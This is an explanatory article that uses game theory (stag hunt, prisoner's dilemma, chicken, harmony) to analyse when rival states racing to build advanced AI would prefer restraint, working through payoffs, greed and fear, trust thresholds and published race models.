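# How rising AI stakes can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma

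## The two games and the payoffs that separate them

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are standard models in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In both games, two parties would do better if both cooperated than if neither did, but they may still fail to cooperate. In a stag hunt, a party refuses because it doubts that the other will cooperate, while in a prisoner's dilemma it refuses even when it is certain the other will.

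Two rival states may each be close to building an AI system that could give its owner a large military and economic lead, but might also escape its owner's control. Each can hold back or race. They face a stag hunt if each would hold back when certain that the other will, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. They face a prisoner's dilemma if each would instead treat the other's restraint as a chance to get ahead. Which game the United States and China are in depends on how each values the possible outcomes, which is an empirical question.

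As Oye (1985) observed in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, because there is no authority above them to enforce those promises. An agreement between A and B helps only if it changes what each side would gain by breaking it, or what each believes about the other.

### Payoffs, greed and fear

Two choices on each side make four possible results. Each state attaches a value to each result, its payoff, and game theorists label the payoffs with four letters:

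- T, for temptation, is a state's payoff when it races and the other holds back.
- R, for reward, is its payoff when both hold back.
- P, for punishment, is its payoff when both race.
- S, for sucker, is its payoff when it holds back and the other races.

A state's payoff covers everything the state cares about, including its own safety, and a higher number means a result it likes better. The argument does not depend on comparing A's payoffs with B's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes the same point about the game in general.

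Greed is T minus R, the gain from racing when the rival holds back. Fear is P minus S, the loss from holding back when the rival races. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) defines both terms this way and adds that they refer only to differences between payoffs, not to feelings. If a government values a lone lead in AI purely because it would feel safer with one, the difference between T and R still counts as greed. Either quantity can be negative. Greed is negative when a state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone.

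A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

### A stag hunt, step by step

Let T be 3, R be 4, P be 2 and S be 0, for both states. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
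|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, so A's best reply is to hold back. Greed is 3 minus 4, or −1. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so A's best reply is to race. Fear is 2 minus 0, or 2. B has the same payoffs, so its best replies are the same.

An outcome is an equilibrium if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. When both hold back, a state that switched to racing would drop from 4 to 3. When both race, a state that switched to restraint would drop from 2 to 0. When only A races, A could rise from 3 to 4 by holding back, and B could rise from 0 to 2 by racing. The same is true with the roles reversed when only B races. The game therefore has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and both states prefer joint restraint.

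The payoffs don't guarantee that A and B will both hold back. With these numbers, holding back is the better bet for A only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above two in three.

### A prisoner's dilemma, step by step

Now raise T from 3 to 5 and leave the other payoffs alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

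If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is the best reply in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. Joint restraint is no longer an equilibrium, because either state could gain 1 by racing. Outcomes with a single racer aren't equilibria either, because the state that held back could raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by racing. Joint racing is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each state 2 instead of the 4 it would get under joint restraint.

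Fear is 2 in both games, but greed rises from −1 in the stag hunt to 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. This changes what a player needs to know to choose correctly. A state in a stag hunt has to judge what its rival will do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a player needs to know only its own payoffs.

The boundary between the two games is at T = 4, where greed is zero. At that point, a state certain of its rival's restraint would be indifferent between restraint and racing, and any doubt would make it race.

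### The neighbouring games

The cell-by-cell check works for any set of payoffs, and *Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the general conditions. Joint restraint is an equilibrium when R is at least as high as T. Joint racing is one when P is at least as high as S. The two lopsided results, in which one state races and the other holds back, are equilibria when T is at least R and S is at least P. Leaving ties aside, the signs of greed and fear determine which results are equilibria. If both states prefer joint restraint to joint racing (R is above P), there are four possible games. The table counts only equilibria in which neither side chooses at random.

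| | Fear positive (P above S) | Fear negative (P below S) |
|---|---|---|
| **Greed positive (T above R)** | Prisoner's dilemma (T=5, R=4, P=2, S=0). Equilibrium: both race. | Chicken (T=5, R=4, P=0, S=2). Equilibria: one races, the other holds back. |
| **Greed negative (T below R)** | Stag hunt (T=3, R=4, P=2, S=0). Equilibria: both hold back, or both race. | Harmony (T=3, R=4, P=0, S=2). Equilibrium: both hold back. |

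In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A crash is the worst result for both, so the best reply to a driver who will not swerve is to swerve. Two states would be playing chicken over AI if each wanted to race while the other held back, but thought a two-sided race so dangerous that it would rather fall behind than join in. In the game called harmony, neither state wants to race even if the other holds back, so each holds back whatever the other does.

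*From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns 2018) describes how small changes in the ranking of outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a stag hunt into a game in which the players' interests fully agree. The same changes work in reverse, so a stag hunt can also become a prisoner's dilemma.

Deadlock is not in the table because it breaks the condition that R is above P. Each state prefers joint racing to joint restraint, for instance because both believe that AI will do far more good than harm and want it soon. With T at 5, P at 4, R at 2 and S at 0, greed is 3 and fear is 4. Both are positive, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is again joint racing. The difference, as Böörs and colleagues explain, is that players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer joint restraint to joint racing, while players in deadlock prefer the reverse. Racing in deadlock is therefore not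 a failure to cooperate. A summary of Oye's essay, adambrown.info's *Oye explaining cooperation under anarchy*, accordingly says that the idea of cooperation does not apply to deadlock, where the players do not want it, or to harmony, where they have no obstacle to overcome. An observer who sees two states racing cannot tell from that alone whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or at the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt.

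Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Each player chooses once between two options, so the games leave out possibilities such as partial restraint and responding to a rival's move. They are better suited to the narrower job of distinguishing two reasons for racing that are easily confused.

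### Where the terms come from

The stag hunt comes from a short passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if every one of them stays at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, Rousseau has no doubt that the man will chase it. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) points out that turning this story into a game requires details Rousseau left out, such as how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays. Skyrms supposes that hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, hunting stag together yields 4 each, and hunting stag alone yields 0. With these payoffs, a hunter who thinks his partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will hunt hare. The stag hunt is also called the assurance game, a name that goes back to the economist Amartya Sen.

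Definitions of the stag hunt differ slightly on T and P, but the equilibria are the same either way. In Skyrms's hunt, T and P are equal. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) requires T to be higher than P, as it is in the stag hunt matrix for A and B.

The prisoner's dilemma is much younger. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a game with prisoner's dilemma payoffs a hundred times in a row. They wanted to know whether real people would arrive at the Nash equilibrium, and suspected that their game was a counterexample to the idea that such equilibria are the natural solutions to games. The players did not settle into the equilibrium. Nash read a draft of Flood's report and replied that this did not show it would be irrational to play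 the equilibrium in a game played only once. Flood later described six experiments of this general kind in *Some Experimental Games* (1958).

The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. A prosecutor tells each of two prisoners that he will go free if he alone confesses. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. Tucker's May 1950 handout, which Rasmusen (2005) traced through correspondence with him, was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

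The terms "greed" and "fear" came later still. *A reparameterization of the prisoner's dilemma game*, by the psychologist Clyde Coombs (1973), recast the dilemma as a conflict within a single player between a risk and an inducement to accept it, "sometimes interpretable as fear and greed respectively". In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied how simulated players learn in chicken, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Izquierdo and colleagues, who replicated and extended that work, associate chicken with greed alone, the stag hunt with fear alone, and the prisoner's dilemma with both.

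Papers in this literature define "fear" differently, so comparing their results requires checking their definitions first. Kim, Ullrich and Krueger (2018), in *The Effects of Greed and Fear in Symmetric and Asymmetric Volunteer’s Dilemmas*, use it for R minus P, following a 1980s usage that goes back to Coombs. In the game they study, a volunteer receives R whatever the other player does, and the fear is that nobody volunteers. Fear in that sense pushes people towards cooperation, while fear as P minus S pushes them away from it.

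The two definitions of fear, P minus S and R minus P, happen to give 2 in both the matrices for A and B, so the difference between them is easy to miss. If P rises to 3, P minus S rises to 3 while R minus P falls to 1. By Kitts and colleagues' own definitions, the stag hunt is the game without greed and snowdrift, another name for chicken, is the game without fear, but in one passage they swap the two.

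### Why it matters which game two states are in

A stag hunt has a cooperative outcome that holds once the players reach it, but a prisoner's dilemma played only once does not. Some game theorists have concluded that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for problems of cooperation, because a problem with that structure would have no solution.

An inspection alone could persuade A to hold back in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that inspectors whom A fully trusts report that B is holding back, and that A has one final choice to make, with no chance for B to respond. In the stag hunt, A holds back because it gets 4 by doing so and only 3 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing would bring A 5 instead of 4, so it races, and better information would not change that. A trusted report would give A a reason to hold back only if something lowered T, the payoff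 for racing alone, below 4, such as a penalty of more than 1 on a lone racer.

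## What changes when the stakes grow

A penalty for racing alone lowers T and a bigger prize raises it, but a change in the stakes rarely affects only one payoff. If advanced AI turns out to be worth twice as much as two states had thought, a lone racer stands to gain more. But the two states may also gain more if both hold back and develop it later and more safely, and a state that falls behind may lose more. Whether the game changes depends on how the four payoffs move relative to one another.

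### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Suppose the stakes grow by a factor k, which multiplies all four payoffs by k. Greed becomes kT − kR, or k times its old value, and fear also grows by a factor of k. Since k is positive, neither changes sign, so every best reply stays the same, and so does the type of game. For example, doubling the payoffs in the stag hunt with T at 3, R at 4, P at 2 and S at 0 gives 6, 8, 4 and 0. Greed goes from −1 to −2 and fear from 2 to 4. A state that is sure its rival will hold back still holds back too, because 8 is more than 6.

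Adding the same amount to all four payoffs makes no difference either, since it cancels out of both T minus R and P minus S. Böörs and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent if adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number turns one into the other. *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2013) uses this fact to fix R at 1 and P at 0 and vary only T and S. Two states can move from one game to another only if the payoffs grow unevenly, so enormous stakes in AI are not by themselves evidence of a prisoner's dilemma.

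To compare games of different sizes, game theorists often divide greed and fear by R minus P, which is how much better off each state is under joint restraint than under joint racing. Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, use these two ratios as the axes of a map of two-player games. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, get the same ratios by rescaling the payoffs so that joint racing is worth 0 and joint restraint 1. In the original stag hunt, R minus P is 2, so normalised greed is −0.5 and normalised fear is 1. Doubling all the payoffs doubles greed, fear and R minus P, so neither ratio changes.

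The measure of fear depends on the divisor. *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) divides P minus S by T minus S instead, as Gächter and colleagues point out. Raising T from 3 to 5 then lowers fear from 2/3 to 2/5, although P and S stay the same. Another index divides P minus S by P alone. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves this index unchanged, but adding a constant to every payoff changes it. With P at 2 and S at 0, the index equals 1, and adding 10 to every payoff cuts it to 1/6 without changing the players' incentives.

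Dividing by R minus P also compares the temptation with what both states would lose if neither held back. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) holds greed and fear at 1 each and treats the dilemma as weaker the larger R minus P becomes. The size of R minus P matters more in repeated dealings, where a state that cheats today may lose the benefits of joint restraint later. In a game played once, a state with positive greed and fear does best by racing, however much joint restraint is worth.

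### How sure a state has to be

In a stag hunt, A holds back only if it is confident enough that B will do the same. Let p be the probability that A gives to B's restraint. Holding back then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing has an expected payoff of pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is better when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what A gains by matching B's restraint, weighted by the chance that B does hold back. The right side is what A loses by holding back while B races, weighted by the chance of that. Since R − T is greed with its sign reversed, and P − S is fear, the condition becomes

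p > fear / (fear − greed).

This fraction is the trust threshold. Restraint is the better choice when the probability of the rival's restraint is above the threshold, and the two choices are equally good exactly at it. In the original stag hunt, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 1), or 2/3. Multiplying all the payoffs by k multiplies the top and bottom by k, so the threshold does not change. Normalised greed and fear give the same threshold because R minus P cancels out.

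Ito and Tanimoto derive the same fraction for a large population in which the more successful strategy spreads. In a stag hunt, this fraction is the share of cooperators at which cooperating and defecting do equally well. Cooperation takes over above that share and dies out below it. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) bases its calculations on a stag hunt in which R is 10, S is 0, and T and P are both 8. Greed is −2 and fear is 8, so a player needs to be 80% sure that the other will cooperate.

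The fraction has a different meaning once greed is positive. In a prisoner's dilemma it no longer gives a threshold, because with T at 5 it equals 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. In chicken, a state does better by racing when the probability that its rival holds back is above the fraction.

A choice is risk-dominant if it is better when the rival is equally likely to race or show restraint. Restraint is therefore risk-dominant in a stag hunt when the trust threshold is below 1/2. This happens when greed plus fear is below zero or, equivalently, when R + S is greater than T + P. In the original stag hunt, R + S is 4 and T + P is 5, so racing is risk-dominant even though both states prefer joint restraint. Restraint would become risk-dominant only if S rose above 1. With S at 1.5, fear falls to 0.5 and the threshold to 1/3.

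A change in payoffs can favour racing without removing the cooperative equilibrium. *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2023) describes three-player stag hunts in which everyone cooperating and everyone defecting are both equilibria, and the relative size of two payoffs determines which one is risk-dominant.

### Doubling the stakes, a worse defeat and a bigger prize

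The table starts from the original stag hunt and raises the stakes in different ways.

| | T, R, P, S | Greed | Fear | Greed and fear divided by R − P | Trust threshold | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 3, 4, 2, 0 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 and 1 | 2/3 | Stag hunt |
| **Everything doubles** | 6, 8, 4, 0 | −2 | 4 | −0.5 and 1 | 2/3 | Stag hunt |
| **S falls to −8** | 3, 4, 2, −8 | −1 | 10 | −0.5 and 5 | 10/11 | Stag hunt |
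| **T rises to 5** | 5, 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 and 1 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |

Lowering S to −8 might represent a discovery that the loser of an AI race would be at the winner's mercy rather than just poorer. A state now has to be about 91% sure that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. But if it is sure, it still prefers to hold back, because S doesn't affect its payoffs when the rival holds back. As S falls further, the threshold approaches 1 but never reaches it. At S = −98, fear is 100 and the threshold is 100/101.

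Raising T to 5 is a smaller change in the numbers, but it changes the game.

Greed depends only on T and R, so a stag hunt can become a prisoner's dilemma only if T rises relative to R. Even if losing the race became ten times worse, the game would remain a stag hunt unless winning also became more attractive compared with joint restraint.

### Every crossing between the four games

As long as R stays above P, two states switch from one of the four games to another when greed or fear changes sign.

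| What happens | Crossings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Greed rises through zero** | Stag hunt to prisoner's dilemma; harmony to chicken | T rises from 3 to 5 while R stays at 4 |
| **Fear rises through zero** | Chicken to prisoner's dilemma; harmony to stag hunt | S falls from 2 to −1 while P stays at 0 |
| **Greed falls through zero** | Prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt; chicken to harmony | T falls from 5 to 3 while R stays at 4 |
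| **Fear falls through zero** | Prisoner's dilemma to chicken; stag hunt to harmony | S rises from −1 to 2 while P stays at 0 |

The table assumes that both states' payoffs change together. If only one state's payoffs shift from one game to another, the two states have different reasons for what they do.

Work on ranked payoffs leads to the same map. If each player ranks the four results from 1 to 4 without ties, there are 576 possible two-by-two games. According to Böörs and colleagues, Anatol Rapoport and two co-authors reduced these to 78 by grouping strategically equivalent games. David Robinson and David Goforth later arranged the games so that neighbours differ by a swap of two adjacent ranks, and Bruns uses their arrangement to trace routes out of social dilemmas. Swapping the best and second-best results changes the sign of greed, which links the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt,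 and chicken to harmony (Bruns's "Concord"). Swapping the two worst results changes the sign of fear, which links the prisoner's dilemma to chicken, and the stag hunt to harmony.

Harmony and the prisoner's dilemma are two swaps apart. Two states that start in harmony can reach the prisoner's dilemma through the stag hunt if fear turns positive first, or through chicken if greed does. The route affects how much warning they get. In the stag hunt they can still settle into joint restraint, but in chicken each is already tempted to race past a restrained rival.

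The game can also change in the reverse direction. Ito and Tanimoto use their map to follow mechanisms that promote cooperation, and find that lowering greed turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, while lowering fear turns it into chicken. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that choose how fast to advance. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At moderate risk, both racing and slowing down are equilibria, and at high risk, only slowing down is. The equilibria change in the same way when a two-by-two game moves from a prisoner's dilemma through a stag hunt to harmony.

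One more border lies where R equals P, and beyond it the game is a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a deadlock for each round of its race, with T at 2.4, P at 2, R at 1 and S at 0.6. The normalised measures would be misleading here because greed and fear are both 1.4, but dividing them by R minus P, which is −1, makes both negative and the game looks like harmony.

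The race as a whole differs from a single round because a player who takes risks may lose everything. Two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 each. Two who always choose the unsafe option expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss. If the chance of losing everything is above about 13%, they do worse than the two safe players, and a game that is a deadlock in each round becomes a social dilemma over the whole race.

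### A growing prize and a fixed cost of cheating

The most direct way for a stag hunt to become a prisoner's dilemma is for the prize to grow while the penalty for cheating stays fixed. Suppose that, compared with joint restraint, racing past a restrained rival brings a raw gain of 2 per unit of stakes and a fixed penalty of 5, perhaps from sanctions and lost trade. If the stakes are s, greed is 2s − 5, which is negative when s is below 2.5, zero at 2.5 and positive above that.

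The trust threshold also depends on fear. If fear equals s, the game develops as follows.

| Stakes | Greed | Fear | Trust threshold | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 1/4 | Stag hunt |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 2/3 | Stag hunt |
| 2.4 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 12/13 | Stag hunt |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | Border |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |

At stakes of 2, greed and fear are the same as in the original stag hunt. Racing is already risk-dominant by then, since the threshold passes 1/2 when the stakes reach 5/3. The states therefore need more and more trust in each other well before the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and joint restraint could break down while it is still an equilibrium.

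A larger fixed penalty only postpones the crossing. If the penalty for cheating were 10 instead of 5, greed would turn positive at stakes of 5. A penalty that grew with the stakes could prevent the crossing. At 2.5 per unit, for example, greed would be −0.5s, which never becomes positive. An agreement between two states could be strong enough when they sign it and too weak a few years later, even if neither has changed its attitude to the other, because the prize has grown and the penalties haven't. The same reasoning applies to the harm from a catastrophe if that harm is fixed, but the result can be different if the harm grows with the stakes.

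*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, has a payoff of this form. With probability π the system does what its developers intend and the first state to deploy it wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a global catastrophe, which costs D. The leader also pays an investment cost, I. If the winner takes the whole prize, the leader's expected payoff is

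πV − (1 − π)D − I.

The prize, V, changes over time, while D and I are fixed. If π is 0.9, D is 100 and I is 8, the leader breaks even when V is 20 and expects to gain 18 when V is 40. A larger V therefore tends to raise T, but greed also depends on R. If the states could collect as much of the extra value by waiting, R would rise as much as T and greed would stay the same.

Cooperation can get harder even as joint restraint becomes more valuable. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), cooperating costs a player C and gives the other player a benefit B, so mutual cooperation is worth B − C to each. In the simulations, payoffs evolved along with strategies, and larger benefits came with larger costs. Mutual cooperation became increasingly rewarding, but defection came to dominate.

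The normalised measures help to explain this. In the one-shot version of this game, greed and fear both equal C, and R minus P equals B − C. Suppose that B is always 2C + 1. If C rises from 1 to 4, the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 5, but greed divided by that reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A single round is a prisoner's dilemma at both values of C, so cooperation depends on repeated play, and the temptation to defect grows proportionally faster than the reward that sustains cooperation.

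### When the payoffs are gambles

A state's payoffs are utilities, not amounts of money or power, so they also reflect its attitude toward risk. The scaling result holds for utilities but may fail for money. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) shows that expecting players to treat strategically equivalent games alike when the payoffs are money comes close to assuming that they don't care about risk.

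A proportional increase in the stakes can make restraint harder for a cautious state, even though the game is still a stag hunt. Suppose an amount x gives the state a utility of 1 − e^(−x/2), so that each further gain adds less than the one before. If the payoffs of 3, 4, 2 and 0 in the original stag hunt are amounts, the state's trust threshold is 0.88 instead of 2/3. Doubling every amount raises it to 0.96.

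Greater risk aversion alone cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma as long as each outcome is certain. *The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) restates John Pratt's 1964 theorem that making a decision-maker more risk-averse amounts to passing its utilities through a function that always rises but gets flatter. Such a function preserves the ranking of outcomes. If a state knows exactly what it would get from racing alone and from joint restraint, and prefers joint restraint, then greed stays negative when the state becomes more risk-averse. Greater risk aversion does raise the trust threshold, because it shrinks the difference between good outcomes more than the difference between bad ones.

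Racing usually leads to a gamble, however. Suppose a lone racer has an even chance of keeping control of its AI system, and gets 10 if it does and 0 if it does not, while the other amounts stay at 4, 2 and 0. A state that cares only about averages values this gamble at 5 and joint restraint at 4, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. For the cautious state, the gamble has a utility of about 0.50 and joint restraint about 0.86, so greed is negative and the game is a stag hunt with a threshold of about 0.63. Both states face the same possible outcomes and probabilities, but their attitudes to risk put them in different games.

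Risk aversion can also make a state prefer to race if joint restraint is the riskier option, perhaps because a third country might overtake both states while they wait.

Suppose that a state can also choose partial restraint, which gives it 3.4 if its rival holds back and 0.9 if its rival races. In the original stag hunt, a state that cares only about average payoffs would never choose this, because tossing a coin between full restraint and racing has a higher expected payoff in both cases (3.5 and 1). The cautious state could reasonably choose it, because for that state no mixture of full restraint and racing is better in both cases. Curello and colleagues show more generally that an increase in risk aversion never rules out an option that was previously reasonable in this sense, and that it can make other options reasonable that a mixture used to beat.

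### A stag hunt that looks like a prisoner's dilemma

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that some writers, including Katzke and Futerman, see the AI race as a trust dilemma (another name for a stag hunt) rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A sceptic could reply that the difference matters little in practice when the trust threshold is close to 1. Rival governments are seldom 91% sure that the other side will cooperate, so they will race in either game, and an outside observer will see the same thing.

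A model in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024) supports this objection. In it, each of two states may be normal or bad. A normal state has stag hunt payoffs, while a bad one always races. Neither state knows the other's type, but each knows how suspicious the other is. Two normal states can both hold back only if each puts the chance that the other is bad at or below one minus the trust threshold, which is 1/11 when S is −8. If even one is more suspicious than that, both race, because the other expects it to race and so races too. They then behave as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each would prefer joint restraint.

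The games have different results when one state can move first and let the other see its choice. Suppose S is still −8 and A decides first. If A races, B will race too, and A gets 2. If A holds back, a normal B will also hold back, because 4 is better than 3, and A gets 4. A bad B will race, and A gets −8. A does better by holding back as long as the chance that B is bad is below 1/6. When the two states had to choose at the same time, the limit was 1/11. A visible first move can therefore lead both states to hold back when they would otherwise have raced.

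In the prisoner's dilemma with T at 5, the same move would fail, because B would race anyway and leave A with 0.

This advantage depends on B reading A's move correctly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B mistakes restraint for racing and races in response. A should then hold back only if the chance that B is bad is below about 7%, compared with 1/11, or about 9%, when both moved at the same time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that moving in turn favours peace when such mistakes are unlikely and undermines it when they are common enough.

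Protecting a state that holds back alone also has different effects in the two games. In the stag hunt, better defences might raise S from −8 to 1.5, for example, so that falling behind would no longer be a disaster. This lowers the trust threshold from 10/11 to 1/3 and makes restraint risk-dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma with T at 5, raising S from 0 to 1.5 reduces fear to 0.5, but each state still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Bruns similarly distinguishes providing assurance, which a stag hunt needs, from overcoming temptation, which is the main problem in a prisoner's dilemma.

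The sceptic has a stronger case when the threshold is high because greed is close to zero. If T is 3.9 and S is 0, the threshold is about 95%, higher than the 91% that results from lowering S to −8. A rise in T of just over 0.1 would turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the game with S at −8 would need a rise of more than 1. Nobody can estimate how much a government values a lone lead in AI precisely enough to be sure whether a game this close to the boundary is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

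## Whether the fear of losing the race adds to the temptation to race

When S fell from 0 to −8 in the original stag hunt, greed stayed at −1, because a state gets S only when it holds back alone. In an actual AI race, a worse defeat could also lower T, because a state that races alone might still come second. It could lower R too if holding back only means going more slowly, because a state might then come second even when both hold back. Greed might therefore change as well.

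Many arguments for racing rely on the fear of defeat. In a well-known example from 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a few months' delay could mean being "permanently left behind", and that any arms control agreement therefore seemed extremely unstable in a tight race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by the philosophy lecturer Papenhausen (2026), quotes this argument and replies with a model in which the fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model built at RAND in which that fear can cause this change.

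### A race that somebody always wins

Abraham and colleagues consider two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between restraint (a baseline pace) and racing (an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk).

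Exactly one country will develop AGI. It gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, where the letters now stand for prizes, not states. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one races, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is between 0 and 1/2. If either races, both suffer a harm of c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

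| | Payoff | With A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.25, c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **T, racing alone** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 50 |
| **R, joint restraint** | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 |
| **P, joint racing** | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 30 |
| **S, restraint alone** | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 10 |

Fear is P minus S. Both contain c, so it cancels out and leaves

fear = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Greed is T minus R. Only T contains c, so

greed = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c = fear − c.

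The trust threshold is fear divided by (fear − greed), which simplifies to fear / c. In the example, fear is 20 and greed is −10, so the threshold is 2/3, as in the original stag hunt.

The two formulas are similar because racing raises a country's chance of coming first by the same amount whatever its rival does. The chance rises from x to 0.5 against a racing rival, and from 0.5 to 1 − x against a restrained one. Either way, the increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A − B is the first-mover advantage. The formulas differ because racing against a restrained rival brings on the cost c, whereas a country whose rival is already racing incurs c whether or not it races.

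Anything that raises fear in this model therefore raises greed by the same amount, unless c changes too.

| | First-mover advantage | c | Fear | Greed | Trust threshold | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 80 | 30 | 20 | −10 | 2/3 | Stag hunt |
| **A rises to 180** | 160 | 30 | 40 | 10 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **B falls to −60** | 160 | 30 | 40 | 10 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |
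| **A rises to 180, c doubles** | 160 | 60 | 40 | −20 | 2/3 | Stag hunt |

The second and third rows have the same greed and fear, so it doesn't matter whether the first-mover advantage grows because winning gets better or because losing gets worse. Doubling the cost c as well restores the original threshold. The cost might rise along with the prize. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it would also make war between great powers more likely.

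Abraham and colleagues require B to be positive, because the second country can adopt AGI once the first has developed it. With A at 100, this condition would keep the example a stag hunt however bad second place became, since greed reaches zero only when B falls to −20. But the algebra works without the condition, because raising A and B by the same amount raises all four payoffs by that amount and changes no incentives. A positive B fits a world where the winner's technology spreads to the loser, and a negative B fits one where the winner uses it to dominate the loser.

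How much racing improves a country's chance of coming first matters as much as the size of the prize. With A, B and c at their original values, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if x, the chance that a country that holds back alone still comes first, drops below 0.125. If racing hardly improved a country's chances, even a huge first-mover advantage would create little greed or fear.

Since c is positive, greed is lower than fear, which rules out chicken. The RAND report's appendix says that chicken could arise if the slower country were more likely to win (x above 0.5) and second place were better than first (B above A). But both factors in (0.5 − x)(A − B) would then be negative, making their product positive, so fear would stay positive. If second place is better than first, perhaps because the second country can easily copy the first one's work, but x stays below 0.5, fear and greed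 are both negative and the game is harmony.

### Restraint in which nobody builds

In Papenhausen's model, each side chooses whether to build superintelligence at all. If neither builds it, each gets 0. If only one side builds it, the builder loses control with probability q, and both sides lose D in the resulting catastrophe. Otherwise the builder gets W, the value of winning, and the other side gets L, which is usually negative. If both build, they are equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence could defeat or block any later one.

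The four payoffs are then:

- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 − qD
- S = (1 − q)L − qD

Because R is zero, greed equals T. It changes sign when (1 − q)W = qD, which gives a crossover at

q = W / (W + D).

Greed is positive below this probability, so the game can be a prisoner's dilemma, while above it the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

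Papenhausen uses this result to answer Hunter Ash, who argued in a tweet that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. Ash would be right only if D were no larger than W. Papenhausen considers a D of nine times W a conservative assumption and points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Estimates of q alone can't settle which game the two sides are in, because the crossover also depends on how each side values winning compared with a catastrophe.

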